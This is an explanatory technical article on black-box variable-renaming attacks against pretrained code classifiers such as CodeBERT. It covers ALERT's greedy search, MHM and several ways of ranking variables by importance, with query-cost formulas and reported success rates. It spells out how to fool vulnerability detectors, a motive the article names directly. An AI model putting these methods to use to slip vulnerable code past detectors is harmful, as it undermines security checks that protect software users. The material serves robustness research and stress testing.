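# Attacking pretrained code models by renaming variables in order of importance

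## What is a renaming attack on a code model?

A code model is a neural network that takes program text as input. Some code models write programs and others classify them, for instance as vulnerable or safe. A renaming attack changes the names of variables in a program to make the model give a different answer, without changing what the program does.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*. A short Java program takes a list of integers, counts how many times each can be halved before it becomes odd, and prints the smallest count. The variable that holds the smallest count so far is named `count`. A classifier that predicts which contest exercise a program solves gives the correct answer, "Shift only". Renaming `count` to `nil` in all four places where it occurs changes the prediction to `*3 or /2`, a different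 exercise, though its title suggests that it also involves halving. The renaming doesn't change the program's output for any input.

Renaming attacks matter for two reasons. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) considers a malicious programmer who writes vulnerable code and wants to get it past an automatic detector. Wen and colleagues treat renamings as a stress test, because teams and organisations name things differently and a model that depends on one naming style will do badly on code written in another. The attacks are much the same in both cases. Many score the variables by importance, rename them in that order, and keep whichever name most reduces the model's performance.

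### Why names matter to the model

The model under attack is called the victim model, and the most common victim is a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT. In *CodeBERT*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained this 125-million-parameter network on GitHub functions in six languages: Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. About 2.1 million of the functions had documentation and 6.4 million did not.

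Most of what matters here comes from a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The training procedure hides 15% of the tokens (words and symbols) in a function and its documentation, and the network has to predict them from the text on both sides. A network trained like this is a masked language model. If $m$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_i$ the token that originally stood at position $i$, the quantity to minimise is

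$$L = -\sum_{i \in m} \log p(x_i \mid x^{\text{masked}})$$

which falls as the network puts more probability on the token the programmer actually wrote. CodeBERT also has a second exercise. Simple language models fill some positions with plausible alternatives, and the network learns to mark each token as original or replaced. Both exercises reward a network for picking up which names usually go with which code.

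Feng and colleagues tested how much of this CodeBERT had learned by hiding the word `min` or `max` in 2,615 pieces of code and having the model choose between the two. Given the documentation and the code on both sides of the gap, CodeBERT chose correctly 85.7% of the time. Given only the documentation and the code before the gap, it chose correctly 59.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

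Pretraining leaves a model that fills gaps. To get a classifier, researchers add one layer on top and continue training on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Every input begins with a special marker, and the network's final vector for that marker, $h$, serves as a summary of the whole program. The new layer turns it into one probability per class:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Because the network combines information from all tokens into $h$, changing a name anywhere in the program can affect all of these probabilities.

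A tokenizer usually splits a name into sub-tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, before the network processes it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. Each sub-token has its own vector, called an embedding. A descriptive name therefore reaches the network as something like a short phrase, with whatever associations its parts picked up in pretraining. Yang and colleagues point out that an extremely long name breaks into many sub-tokens, and that this alone may shift the output.

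A compiler uses a local variable's name only to link the places that refer to the same variable, so any other unused name would work equally well.

A classifier can identify what many programs do without seeing their names. In *CodeNet*, Puri, Kung and colleagues (2021) trained several classifiers to tell which of 250 exercises a Java program solves. One used only the frequencies of certain operators and keywords, discarding every identifier (every name the programmer chose), and reached 71% accuracy. A network that kept the order of those same tokens reached 89.5%. C-BERT, a pretrained relative of CodeBERT that also reads names, reached 97.4%. The gap between the last two overstates the effect of names, because C-BERT was also pretrained and had a different architecture. On two sets of C++ programs, C-BERT scored slightly lower than the network without names, with 93.8% against 94.0% on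 one and 91.8% against 93.7% on the other. Puri and colleagues suspected that this was partly because C++ contestants used less descriptive variable names and pasted the same constants into every submission.

The structure of a program is often enough to identify the exercise it solves. When renaming `count` to `nil` changes the classifier's answer, the most likely explanation is that fine-tuning made it rely on names more than the task requires.

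Attacks also often target two other models, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) adds a data-flow graph to the masked-token training, recording which other variables each variable's value comes from. *CodeT5* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) has a decoder as well as an encoder, so it can generate text, and its training includes picking out identifiers and recovering them when masked. Renaming still changes GraphCodeBERT's input, because the names go in as tokens alongside the graph, though the graph's edges stay the same. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but researchers still build on them. For example, *CodeT5-RNN* (2026) takes its embeddings from CodeT5's encoder.

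### What makes a renaming valid

Yang and colleagues give the example of a C function, `buffer_empty`, that takes a parameter `buffer` of type `Buffer` and checks whether `buffer->offset` is zero. Their attack, ALERT, renames the parameter to `queue` in the two places it appears, and a classifier that had been right about the function is now wrong. ALERT doesn't rename the function, the type `Buffer` or the field `offset`, because those names have meaning outside the function.

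The attack has to rename every occurrence of the variable. If it misses one, a C or Java compiler will usually report an undeclared variable, while Python may fail only when it reaches that line, or silently create a second variable. The new name has to be legal in the language, which rules out keywords such as `while`. The halving program's new name, `nil`, is legal in Java but would not be in Ruby, where it is a keyword. The new name must also not already appear in the program. The halving program already uses `temp` for the number being counted, so renaming `count` to `temp` would merge two variables that the program needs to keep separate.

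ALERT enforces this with a parser that collects the local variables defined in the snippet. It skips any variable that shares a name with a field. This caution is sensible because many of the examples are single functions cut from large projects, so accidentally renaming a field would break code that isn't in the file.

A valid name can still look absurd. An earlier attack, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), samples replacement names at random, and on the same function it renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The compiler accepts both that name and `queue`. Yang and colleagues use the term "naturalness" for whether a programmer would accept a name too.

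### The four tasks

Most of the experiments use some or all of the same four classification tasks.

*Vulnerability detection* is the task of deciding whether a C function contains a security flaw. The data come from *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019), for which four security researchers spent about 600 hours sorting code changes into those that fixed a vulnerability and those that did not. The version of a function just before a fix is labelled vulnerable, and the version before any other change is labelled clean. The attack studies use 27,318 functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU. C is not among CodeBERT's six pretraining languages, so the model is first trained on it during fine-tuning.

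*Clone detection* is the task of deciding whether two Java methods do the same thing. The benchmark, BigCloneBench, contains more than six million true clone pairs and 260,000 false ones, covering ten common functionalities. Yang and colleagues used a balanced sample of true and false pairs that was small enough to attack.

*Authorship attribution* is the task of identifying who wrote a program. The files are Python solutions from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. The original collection had ten files from each of 70 authors, but some were actually C++, and removing them left 660. Unlike in the other tasks, a person's choice of names is real evidence of the right answer, so it is arguably reasonable for a model to change its prediction after a renaming. Such a change is harder to defend when the task is to detect whether a function has a security hole.

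*Problem classification* is the task from the `count` example. Its dataset, Java250, contains 75,000 Java programs submitted to two online judges, AIZU and AtCoder, and the classes are 250 exercises. Puri and colleagues drew Java250 from their larger CodeNet collection.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on all four tasks, with these sizes and accuracies before any attack:

| Task | Dataset | Training / test examples | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
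|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | Devign | 21,854 / 2,732 | 63.98% | 62.45% | 62.74% |
| Clone detection | BigCloneBench | 90,102 / 4,000 | 93.68% | 96.28% | 95.55% |
| Authorship attribution | Google Code Jam | 528 / 132 | 82.58% | 75.00% | 78.03% |
| Problem classification | Java250 | 62,500 / 12,500 | 95.25% | 97.07% | 92.07% |

The vulnerability detectors are wrong on more than a third of the functions before anyone attacks them.

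### What the attacker sees, and how to count success

These attacks assume black-box access with scores. The attacker can submit any program and get back the predicted label and its probability, but cannot see the model's weights or gradients. Yang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that model owners usually run their models on remote servers. Here $M(x)$ denotes the label the model gives to program $x$, and $M(x)[y]$ denotes the probability it assigns to label $y$.

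The attacker uses the model's probabilities to decide which renamings to keep. Suppose a renaming lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.70. The model still predicts the correct label, so an attacker who saw only labels would learn nothing, but the lower probability shows that the renaming brought the model closer to a mistake. Some hosted models don't return these probabilities, and Wen and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example.

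The goal is any wrong answer at all. An attack on program $x$ succeeds if it finds a valid renaming $x'$ with $M(x') \neq M(x)$. Over a set $X$ of programs, the success rate is

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in X : M(x') \neq M(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

Yang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both exclude from $X$ every program that the victim model misclassifies before any renaming, since there is no correct answer to overturn. This also means the attacker can take the model's first prediction as the correct label. Yang and colleagues also exclude programs without local variables, since they have nothing to rename.

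A success rate is therefore a share of the model's correct answers. If a model has accuracy $a$ and the attack succeeds at rate $s$, the model still gets roughly $a(1-s)$ of the test set right, so a detector with 64% accuracy is right about 32% of the time after an attack with a 50% success rate. The attack also runs on different sets of programs for two models with different accuracies, which makes small gaps between their success rates hard to interpret. Some of these sets are small. Wen and colleagues' CodeBERT gets 82.58% of 132 authorship files right, which leaves 109 to attack, so one program changes the success rate by almost a percentage point.

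The query count measures cost: how many times the attack calls the victim model. Owners of remote models may charge for calls, limit them, or notice an unusual number of them. If $q(x)$ is the number of calls spent on program $x$, the average over a set $A$ of programs is

$$\text{query count} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} q(x)$$

Papers differ in their choice of $A$. Yang and colleagues describe counting the calls made while the attack runs on all of $X$, whereas Wen and colleagues describe counting the calls that went into successful examples. Failed attacks tend to use more calls, because the search stops early only when it succeeds, so the second method will generally give a lower count. Comparing query counts from different papers therefore requires checking which $A$ each one used.

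Yang and colleagues also report the share of variables changed. If program $i$ has $m_i$ local variables and the attack renames $n_i$ of them, then

$$\text{share of variables changed} = \frac{\sum_i n_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

A lower share is better for the attacker because fewer edits are harder to spot. The formula pools the variables from all programs before dividing, which gives programs with more variables more weight. If one program has two variables, both renamed, and another has eighteen, one of them renamed, the pooled share is 3 out of 20, or 15%, whereas the average of the two programs' shares is about 53%.

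## How does the greedy attack work, step by step?

ALERT starts with a greedy search called Greedy-Attack, which Yang and colleagues describe roughly as follows:

1. Parse the program and list its local variables. Submit the unchanged program to the victim model and note the correct label $y$ and its probability.
2. Give each variable an importance score by hiding its name and measuring how far the probability of $y$ falls.
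3. Sort the variables from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Take the first variable. For each of its candidate names, rename every occurrence and submit the resulting program.
5. If the model gives one of these programs a different label, stop and return that program.
6. Otherwise keep the program with the lowest probability of $y$, and go back to step 4 with the next variable.

The search fails if it gets through all the variables without changing the label.

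Let $c_0$ be the original program, $v_1, v_2, \dots$ the sorted variables and $C_j$ the pool of candidate names for $v_j$. If $c[v \to n]$ is the program $c$ with every $v$ renamed to $n$, step 6 amounts to

$$c_j = c_{j-1}[v_j \to n_j], \qquad n_j = \arg\min_{n \in C_j} M(c_{j-1}[v_j \to n])[y]$$

When the attack tests names for the second variable, the program already has a new name for the first. The attack doesn't go back to the first variable, which makes the search greedy.

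ALERT's pseudocode checks the label after each name and stops at the first change, but the accompanying text describes sending all the variants for one variable to the model and then looking at the results. The second way uses a few more queries on the last variable. The pseudocode also picks the best of the new names without comparing it to the current one, so if every candidate raises the probability of the correct label, the search as printed still adopts the one that raises it least.

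### A worked example

Suppose a detector classifies C functions as vulnerable or safe, and it correctly labels one function as vulnerable with probability 0.80. The function has three local variables, which the scoring step ranks in the order `len`, `buffer`, `i`. The variables occur a total of nine times, and each variable has three candidate names. All the numbers in this example are invented.

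| Query | Program submitted | Probability of "vulnerable" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 0.80 | Correct label |
| 2–10 | Original with one occurrence hidden at a time | Varies | Ranking: `len`, `buffer`, `i` |
| 11 | `len` → `size` | 0.72 | |
| 12 | `len` → `total` | 0.61 | Lowest of the three, so kept |
| 13 | `len` → `n` | 0.78 | |
| 14 | `len` → `total`, `buffer` → `data` | 0.64 | |
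| 15 | `len` → `total`, `buffer` → `queue` | 0.47 | Label changes, stop |

With only two classes, the label changes once the probability drops below 0.5. The attack has used 1 + 9 + 3 + 2 = 15 queries. It never tries the third name for `buffer` or any name for `i`.

ALERT used nine of its 15 queries to rank the variables, because it hides one occurrence at a time. This share is large because the program has so few candidate names. With 30 names per variable, the same nine queries would be a small part of the total.

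The attack also doesn't check whether both renamings were necessary. Changing `buffer` to `queue` alone might have been enough, but the search tried that name only after renaming `len`, and it stops as soon as the label changes.

A real attack looks much the same. The code repository for ALERT, *attack pretrain models of code*, by Yang, Shi and He, includes a log of an attack on a CodeBERT vulnerability detector. Renaming `p` to `php` lowered the probability of the correct label from 0.599 to 0.502, which was not quite enough to change the prediction. Renaming `extradata` to `extadata` then lowered it to 0.479, and the attack succeeded after 148 queries.

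The same repository includes a run of MHM, the random-sampling attack, on the same function with the same pool of names. It took 713 queries over 26 rounds, about 27 per round, and ended with five variables renamed. MHM can accept a renaming that makes things worse for the attacker. In round 13 it changed `up` (originally `p`) to `point`, and the probability rose from 0.562 to 0.597, close to its starting value. The greedy attack got most of its effect from renaming `p` once.

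### The text attacks it came from

The loop is older than ALERT. Researchers first used it to attack classifiers of ordinary text, such as film reviews, by replacing words with synonyms.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early version called PWWS. For each word in the original text, PWWS tests every synonym and picks the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then orders the words by combining that drop with the drop caused by setting the word to "unknown", and replaces them in that order until the label changes. Because PWWS picks all the synonyms before it replaces any words, its choices can't take account of earlier replacements.

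TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), is closer to ALERT. It ranks words by deleting each in turn, then searches for replacements in the text as modified so far. For each word, it considers up to 50 synonyms and discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. If any of the remaining synonyms change the label, it returns the one that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise, it keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, if any lowers it, and moves on to the next word.

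*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaced the synonym list with BERT, a masked language model pretrained on ordinary text, which suggests words that fit the context. The attack was used against classifiers fine-tuned from BERT itself. It ranks words by masking them and tries replacements only for a set percentage at the top of the ranking. On film reviews averaging 215 words, it cut a classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% with 454 queries per review, while TextFooler cut it to 13.6% with 1,134 queries.

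Yang and colleagues cite BERT-Attack as the inspiration for ranking variables, and ALERT also uses a masked language model, to generate candidate names. ACCENT, the attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021), had already used ranked renaming against models that write comments for code. It collects identifiers from the whole dataset, shortlists the nearest ones for each identifier in the program, and makes the best replacements in ranked order.

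A text attack can replace a single occurrence of a word, but a renaming attack has to change every occurrence of a variable. ALERT therefore adds up the effects of hiding each occurrence, so a variable that matters little in any one place can still rank high if it appears often.

### The cost in queries

The most expensive case is a failed search, because it tries every name for every variable. Suppose a program has $V$ variables, variable $j$ occurs $o_j$ times, and its pool holds $k_j$ names. The attack then makes at most

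$$Q_{\max} = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{V} o_j + \sum_{j=1}^{V} k_j$$

queries. If every pool holds $k$ names and the variables occur $O$ times in total, this is $1 + O + Vk$. The invented program could have cost 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 queries. With 30 names per variable it could have cost 100.

ALERT's pools can be larger than that. It keeps the 30 best names for each occurrence of a variable and merges the lists, so a variable that occurs three times may have up to 90 candidates. A program with nine variable occurrences could require up to $1 + 9 + 270 = 280$ queries.

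Trying every combination would take far more trials. Each variable can keep its name or take one of $k$ new ones, so there are $(k+1)^V - 1$ possible renamings, ignoring clashes between names. The invented program has only 63, but it would have 29,790 with 30 new names per variable, and a program with ten variables and 30 new names for each would have about $8 \times 10^{14}$.

A greedy search can also do without a ranking. In each round it tries every name for every variable that it hasn't yet renamed, and keeps the best change overall. The first round takes $Vk$ queries, the second $(V-1)k$, and so on, which adds up to

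$$k \cdot \frac{V(V+1)}{2}$$

With ten variables and 30 names each, this takes 1,650 queries, while a ranked search takes 300 plus the queries used for scoring. Ranking saves nothing on a very small program such as the invented one, where both methods need at most 19 queries, including the first query on the original.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared unranked and ranked search on text. They attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, taking synonyms from the HowNet lexicon. Ranking words by hiding them cut the average number of queries from 3,668 to 344 and lowered the success rate only slightly, from 93.2% to 92.3%. On shorter film reviews, ranking cut queries from 214 to 58 but lowered the success rate much more, from 78.6% to 53.6%. Most functions have far fewer variables than a review has words, so ranking probably saves less on code than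 on long reviews.

Unranked search is still in use, for example in Strike, an attack that Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*. Strike first has a language model rewrite parts of the program, for example by inserting lines that do nothing. If the victim model still gives the right answer, Strike renames identifiers greedily, trying 30 names for every remaining identifier in each round. To save work, it stops after two renamings in a row that bring no improvement.

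### Why it can miss a renaming that works

A greedy search tests only a small part of the possible combinations of names. It can miss the best one because the network classifies all the tokens together, so the effect of one name can depend on the others. If each new name had the same effect whatever the other variables were called, choosing the best name for each variable in a two-class task would give the best combination, and the order would affect only the number of queries.

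Here is another invented case. A function has two variables, `src` and `dst`, with two candidate names each, and the table gives the probability of the correct label for every combination:

| | Keep `dst` | `dst` → `output` | `dst` → `target` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep `src` | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| `src` → `input` | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| `src` → `origin` | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Only the combination of `origin` and `target` changes the label. If `src` ranks first, the attack renames it to `input`, because 0.61 is lower than 0.72. The lowest it can then reach by renaming `dst` is 0.56, so it fails. It never tries `origin` with `target`, because it rejected `origin` in the first step.

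The attack would have succeeded in the opposite order. It would have renamed `dst` to `target` first, at 0.75, and then found `origin` at 0.45. It fails because it starts with the most important variable, which is `src` because renaming it has the larger effect by itself.

The attack can also choose a worse name when a task has many classes, because it uses only the correct class's probability, while the label changes only when another class overtakes the correct one. Suppose one name leaves the correct class at 0.40 and another class at 0.38, while a second name leaves the correct class at 0.35 and no other class above 0.10. The search keeps the second name, although the first brought the model much closer to a mistake. This can't happen in vulnerability detection, which has only two classes, but it can when a model has to choose among 250 contest exercises.

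Attackers can search more widely in several ways. Strike accepts a limited number of renamings that don't help, in case the next one does, and keeps the best program found so far. When Greedy-Attack fails on a program, ALERT runs a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates whole sets of renamings.

### The test against random sampling

Yang and colleagues compared Greedy-Attack with MHM, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, had introduced two years earlier. MHM normally draws on a large fixed collection of names. For this test Yang and colleagues gave it ALERT's candidate names instead, so that any difference in success would come from the search. These are the success rates, without ALERT's genetic stage:

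| Victim model | Task | MHM, same names | Greedy search | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Vulnerability detection | 35.66% | 49.42% | 13.76 |
| CodeBERT | Clone detection | 20.05% | 23.20% | 3.15 |
| CodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 19.27% | 30.28% | 11.01 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Vulnerability detection | 55.17% | 71.98% | 16.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Clone detection | 3.42% | 6.75% | 3.33 |
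| GraphCodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 32.11% | 46.79% | 14.68 |

Greedy search did better in all six cases. The paper's text gives its advantage on CodeBERT clone detection as 15.71%, which is the relative gain from 20.05% to 23.20%. The difference is only 3.15 percentage points, the unit the text uses for the other two tasks. The authorship results are based on few programs. The CodeBERT percentages for that task match 33 and 21 successes out of 109, a difference of 12 programs.

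Greedy search also made 82.57% fewer queries than MHM. Much of this difference probably comes from programs on which neither attack works. Yang and colleagues let MHM run for up to 100 rounds with about 30 samples in each, so a failed attack could take around 3,000 queries even on a program with few variables. Greedy search stops when it runs out of variables. The 100-round limit probably didn't lower MHM's success rate much, since in a trial on 5% of the vulnerability test data, more than 95% of MHM's successes came before round 100.

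Greedy-Attack ranks the variables and tries every name for each, whereas MHM picks variables and names at random. Because the attacks differ in both ways, the results don't show how much of Greedy-Attack's advantage comes from the ranking.

Wen and colleagues later repeated the comparison on three models and four tasks, again giving both attacks the same names. Greedy search succeeded on 45.14% of programs on average, compared with 38.0% for MHM, and used about 86% fewer queries. The reported average for greedy search is 24,916 queries. Even if the attack tried 30 separate names for every occurrence of a variable, a program would need about 800 occurrences to require that many queries. The figure probably counts something other than calls on a single program, so the ratio between the two attacks is more informative than the absolute counts.

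MHM beat greedy search in three of Wen and colleagues' 12 cases. One was vulnerability detection with GraphCodeBERT, where MHM succeeded on 70.57% of programs and greedy search on 58.02%. Yang and colleagues had found greedy search almost 17 percentage points better on the same task with the same kind of model. Greedy search's advantage in success rate also depended on the replacement names. When Wen and colleagues used random strings of characters instead of plausible names, both attacks had a success rate of about 45.6%, though greedy search still needed about a twelfth as many queries as MHM.

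## How are identifiers ranked by importance?

Before a greedy search renames anything, it needs an order in which to visit the variables. Some attacks get one by hiding each variable's name and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls, while others try out a few real names. The methods can disagree completely, even about a program as small as this invented C function:

```c
void copy_name(char *dst, char *src) {
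    int i = 0;
    while (src[i] != 0) {
        dst[i] = src[i];
        i++;
    }
    dst[i] = 0;
}
```

The function copies text from `src` to `dst` without checking whether it fits, a well-known kind of security hole. Suppose a detector assigns a probability of 0.80 to the correct label, "vulnerable". All the probabilities for this function are invented. The parameters `dst` and `src` occur three times each, and the counter `i` occurs six times.

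### Hiding a name in one place or everywhere

ALERT hides one occurrence at a time. It replaces the name with the unknown token, a special vocabulary entry for text that a tokenizer can't represent. Yang and colleagues define the importance of the token at position $i$ as

$$\text{IS}_i = M(c)[y] - M(c_{-i})[y]$$

where $c_{-i}$ is the program with only that token hidden. The score of a variable $v$ is the sum over $\text{pos}(v)$, all the positions where it occurs:

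$$\text{OIS}(v) = \sum_{i \in \text{pos}(v)} \text{IS}_i$$

A positive score means the name helps the model reach the correct answer. A negative score means the name already misleads the model, and ALERT visits such variables last. Scoring takes one query per occurrence.

Yang and colleagues compare this score to a gradient, which an attacker with the model's weights can use to find where a small change to the input would change the output most. Gradients require much less computation. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) estimates the importance of every word in a sentence with one forward and one backward pass through the network, by taking the dot product of each word's embedding with the gradient. Measuring importance by removing words takes one pass per word. An attacker with black-box access has no gradients, so must query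 the model once for each hidden name.

WIR-Random, an attack by Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation*, renames every occurrence of a variable to `UNK` at once. It ranks the variables by the change in the model's output, then gives them random new names in that order. If the output in question is the probability of the correct label, the score is

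$$\text{WIR}(v) = M(c)[y] - M(c[v \to \texttt{UNK}])[y]$$

and costs one query per variable. Zeng and colleagues refer to the magnitude of the difference. If they take the absolute value, a variable whose name misleads the model can rank as high as one whose name helps it.

Here are both scores for `copy_name`:

| Variable | Drop from hiding each occurrence alone | ALERT's score | Drop from hiding all occurrences (WIR) |
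|---|---|---|---|
| `dst` | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| `src` | 0.03, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| `i` | 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

ALERT ranks the variables `i`, `src`, `dst`, and WIR-Random ranks them in the opposite order. When ALERT hides one occurrence of `dst`, the other two are still visible to the model, so the probability hardly changes. WIR-Random hides all three at once. Each hidden occurrence of `i` lowers the probability slightly, perhaps just because a strange token appears in the middle of a loop, and ALERT adds up all six drops. Hiding the six occurrences together lowers the probability much less than that sum suggests.

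A bad order can slow the search. ALERT collects up to 30 candidate names for each occurrence, so `i` could have as many as 180, and the search would try them all before reaching `src`.

TextFooler, the text attack that ranks words by deleting them, also gives extra weight to any word whose deletion changes the label. If deleting word $w$ from text $x$ changes the label from $y$ to $y'$, the score is

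$$\big(M(x)[y] - M(x_{-w})[y]\big) + \big(M(x_{-w})[y'] - M(x)[y']\big)$$

which adds the rise of the new label to the fall of the old one. *BufferSearch* (2023), which borrows this score, prints the second bracket with its sign reversed. That must be a slip, because in a two-class task the brackets would then cancel, and every word that flips the label would score zero. ALERT has no second bracket. With two classes the bracket would simply double the score of any occurrence that flips the label, but with 250 classes it would carry new information, because it shows how much of the lost probability has gone to one rival class.

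A model that writes text or code has no single label to track. For such models, Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, mask one input token and compare the logits of the output tokens, which are the network's raw scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If $o_t$ is the logit of the correct output token at step $t$ and $o'_t$ is its counterpart after masking, the influence of input token $x_i$ is

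$$I(x_i) = (o_1 + \dots + o_n) - (o'_1 + \dots + o'_q)$$

This score is hard to interpret because the two outputs can differ in length. If every output token has a logit of 8, five tokens add up to 40 and four add up to 32. A masked token would therefore score 8 if masking it only shortened the output by one token, even if the model's confidence in each remaining token were unchanged. Logits are also a problem because adding the same amount to all of them at one step changes the sum but not the probabilities.

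CodeAttack scores every token, including keywords and brackets, because it can change operators as well as names. `copy_name` has 49 words and symbols, so scoring it would take at least 49 queries. Jha and Reddy report that complete attacks on code translation took an average of about 37 queries for CodeT5 and 26 for CodeBERT. Either the programs were very short or these counts leave out the scoring queries.

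### Trying out real names

RNNS, the attack that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, introduced, doesn't hide anything. It renames each variable to 16 fixed test names in turn, each between one and five characters long, and records the probability of every class. With $C$ classes, and $P_v^i$ standing for the 16 probabilities of class $i$, the score is

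$$\text{uncertainty}(v) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \text{Var}(P_v^i)$$

A high score means that the choice of name makes a big difference to the output. Scoring takes 16 queries per variable.

Suppose RNNS used only four test names on `copy_name`. The probabilities of the two classes add up to 1, so both have the same variance, and their average is just the variance for "vulnerable".

| Variable | Probability of "vulnerable" under four test names | Variance | Largest drop from 0.80 |
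|---|---|---|---|
| `dst` | 0.60, 0.62, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.0002 | 0.22 |
| `src` | 0.80, 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.0125 | 0.30 |
| `i` | 0.79, 0.77, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.00005 | 0.03 |

RNNS would start with `src`, which neither ALERT nor WIR-Random ranks first. Renaming `dst` causes a larger average drop (0.20) than renaming `src` (0.15). But a greedy search keeps only the best name it finds, so it benefits from a variable whose replacement names vary widely in effect.

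However, variance doesn't distinguish increases in probability from decreases. If a variable's four names gave probabilities of 0.80, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.98, the variance would be 0.0045. The variable would rank well above `dst`, although none of those names helps the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also warn against test names that are much longer or shorter than the original. Such names change the program so much that the model's confidence drops sharply whichever one the attack uses. The probabilities are then close together, so their variance no longer measures the variable's importance.

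PWWS combines hiding with real names. Ren and colleagues call the drop from hiding a word its saliency, $S$. With $\Delta$ for the drop from the best replacement, their score, applied to variables, is

$$H(v) = \frac{e^{S(v)}}{\sum_u e^{S(u)}} \cdot \Delta(v)$$

where the sum runs over all the variables. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1.

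With the drops from hiding all occurrences as saliencies, the weights for `dst`, `src` and `i` are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30. Multiplying these by the largest drops from the four test names gives scores of 0.080, 0.100 and 0.009, so `src` again ranks first. The weights are nearly equal because saliencies are differences between probabilities, which are too small for the softmax to separate much. A variable with a saliency of 0.30 gets only 35% more weight than one with a saliency of zero, so in practice the order depends mostly on how large a drop the best replacement causes.

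Yoo and colleagues describe the PWWS ranking as the product of the two drops, without a softmax. Under that version, `dst` would rank first, with a score of 0.048 against 0.042 for `src`.

ACCENT, the attack on models that write code comments, evaluates identifiers only by actually replacing them. It picks the best combination of identifier and candidate name by how much the substitution changes the score, according to *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023).

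### What a ranking costs

The table gives the number of scoring queries, excluding the first query on the original program. $V$ is the number of variables, $O$ is their total number of occurrences, and $k$ is the number of candidate names per variable.

| Method | Scoring queries | For `copy_name` |
|---|---|---|
| WIR-Random | $V$ | 3 |
| ALERT | $O$ | 12 |
| RNNS | $16V$ | 48 |
| CodeAttack | One per input token | At least 49 |
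| PWWS, applied to variables | $V + Vk$ | 93, if $k = 30$ |

When PWWS scores variables for a renaming attack, it also finds which name to use for each one. It then needs at most $V$ more queries to apply those names one by one. On `copy_name`, this brings the total to as many as 96 queries, compared with 93 for a greedy search that ranks variables by hiding each one entirely and then tries all 30 names for each. The difference is much larger when an attack is easy, because a greedy search may succeed on its first variable and stop, whereas PWWS has to test every name for every variable before it starts renaming. In Yoo and colleagues' attack on Yelp reviews with HowNet synonyms, ranking with PWWS led to an average of 1,300 queries per review, compared with 344 when ranking by hiding words.

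Du and colleagues propose BeamAttack, which bases much of its order on syntax instead. They found that renaming identifiers inside `for` and `if` statements was the most effective. BeamAttack therefore groups identifiers by the kind of statement they appear in, and starts with the groups where earlier attacks were most likely to succeed. Ordering the groups requires no queries on the program under attack, but the order can't reflect anything specific to that program.

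### Static and dynamic rankings

ALERT, RNNS and the original PWWS use a static ranking, which they compute once, before the first renaming. A dynamic ranking rescores the remaining variables after each renaming. Wen and colleagues proposed dynamic rankings because a variable's importance might change when the names around it change. They combined dynamic rankings with hiding names and also with RNNS's test names.

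If hiding a whole variable takes one query, a dynamic ranking takes $V$ queries before the first renaming, $V-1$ before the second, and so on, for a maximum of

$$V + (V-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{V(V+1)}{2}$$

Ranking $V$ variables once takes $V$ model queries, and re-ranking the remaining variables after each rename adds $V(V-1)/2$ more. Both figures are 16 times as large with RNNS's test names. With ALERT's score, both are multiplied by the number of times each variable occurs, if that number is the same for all variables.

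For a program with ten variables, scoring by masking whole variables takes 10 queries with a static ranking and 55 with a dynamic one. Trying 30 names for each variable takes another 300 queries in both cases, so the dynamic ranking adds only about 15% to the total. Scoring with 16 test names per variable takes 160 queries with a static ranking and 880 with a dynamic one, which raises the total from 460 to 1,180. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues measured this with a wider search than the greedy one, recomputing the ranking took about 25% more queries with masking and 3.5 times as many with test names.

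In each round, the attack with a dynamic ranking tries 16 names for every remaining variable, then 30 for the variable it has chosen. This takes so many queries that the attack starts to resemble the unranked greedy search, which needs up to 1,650 queries on the same program.

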